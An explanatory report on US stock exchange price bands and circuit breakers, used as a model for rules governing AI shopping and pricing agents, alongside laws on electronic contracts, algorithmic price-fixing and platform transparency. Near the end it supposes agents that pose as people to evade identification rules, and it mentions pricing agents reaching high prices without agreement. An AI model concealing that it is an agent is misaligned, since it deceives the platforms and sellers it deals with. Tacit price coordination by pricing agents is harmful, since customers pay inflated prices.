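US stock exchanges have limited sudden price moves for over a decade, in response to the flash crash of 2010. Their joint plan, known as Limit Up-Limit Down, sets a band around each stock's reference price, which is normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. Exchanges must prevent trades outside the band. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes and many exchange-traded funds, and Tier 2 contains most others. After amendments that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved in 2019, the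 bands were as follows:

| Reference price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is smaller | 75% or $0.15, whichever is smaller |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double for Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks at $3.00 or less.

A Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $100 can therefore trade between $95 and $105. If its average price over the next five minutes is $96, the band becomes $91.20 to $100.80. The limits change many times a day, but the formula stays the same, so this is a fixed contextual rule. The trading agents on both sides can work out the band from public prices before they send an order.

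When the lowest offer to sell a stock drops to the bottom of the band, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading in it for five minutes unless buyers take all the offers at that price or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds. The same rule applies when the highest bid reaches the top of the band. An agent can't be sure whether a pause will follow, because that depends on everyone else's orders. The exchange may also choose to pause trading when a stock's quotes are partly outside the band and trading looks abnormal.

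Separate circuit breakers cover the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., trading in all US stocks stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The 7% threshold stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

The exchanges have to propose any change to the bands together, and the SEC publishes the proposal for comment before deciding. This takes months, but it gives traders time to object and to reprogram their agents. The plan began as a pilot in 2013 and became permanent in 2019, which gave the exchanges six years of evidence. During turbulent trading on the morning of 24 August 2015, the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds, by the SEC staff's count. The exchanges later changed how trading resumes after a pause.

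A marketplace couldn't simply copy this design. Every share of a company is the same, so one reference price works for everyone, whereas a used heater may be the only one of its kind. Exchanges can also tolerate slow amendments because the formula adjusts to prices automatically. If a marketplace had to wait months for a regulator before responding to a new type of fraud, its customers could lose a lot of money.

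### Which public laws already apply?

Most of the law on transactions by agents predates language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract with each other even if no person reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents anyone from rejecting a contract only because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract binds. The shop in the heater example can therefore usually hold the shopper to the purchase.

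These laws are less clear about an agent's mistakes. Under the 1999 act, a person who orders 11 heaters instead of one can sometimes cancel if the shop's software gave no chance to correct the error. The rule doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the shopper's own agent. Federal protection against unauthorised card payments has a similar gap, because a shopper who switched the agent on has arguably authorised what it bought.

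Competition law also applies to pricing agents. Firms may not use software to carry out an agreement to fix prices, and since January 2026 a California law has specifically banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of such an agreement. These laws are harder to apply to agents that reach high prices without an agreement, like some of the firms in the Cournot market. Stockbrokers must check orders against preset limits before sending them to an exchange, whether a person or an agent placed them.

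Public law can also limit how a platform changes and enforces its own rules. A 2019 EU regulation requires online platforms to give businesses at least 15 days' notice of new terms, and more if businesses need longer to make technical changes. A platform that suspends a business must give reasons, and larger platforms must have an internal complaints system. An American seller has such protection only if the contract provides it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing this regulation as part of a wider simplification of digital law, so European sellers may also depend more on their contracts in future.

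The United Nations adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, which covers contracts that AI systems form or perform. It is a template for legislatures and binds nobody until a country enacts it. Mandates aren't public law either, and a shop has to follow the protocol only if it has agreed to.

### What platforms don't publish

The exchanges' records make it possible to count every pause and check whether the bands worked as intended. Amazon and eBay publish little data for checking their rules on agents in the same way. Outsiders can't tell how many agents Amazon has asked to stop, how often it has mistaken a person for an agent, or how many sellers have won an appeal. They therefore don't know whether Amazon's broad powers make access unpredictable in practice or whether Amazon hardly ever uses them.

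Even the platforms' own records would leave out some of the agents that matter most, those that pose as people. Suppose a site logs 10,000 purchases by agents that identify themselves, and 9,900 of those purchases follow all the other rules, so compliance appears to be 99%. If agents posing as people made another 10,000 purchases, the true rate would be 49.5%, because all of those purchases broke the rule that agents must identify themselves.

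Researchers could fill part of the gap by sending their own agents to a site and recording which ones it blocks, but on eBay they would need eBay's permission first.
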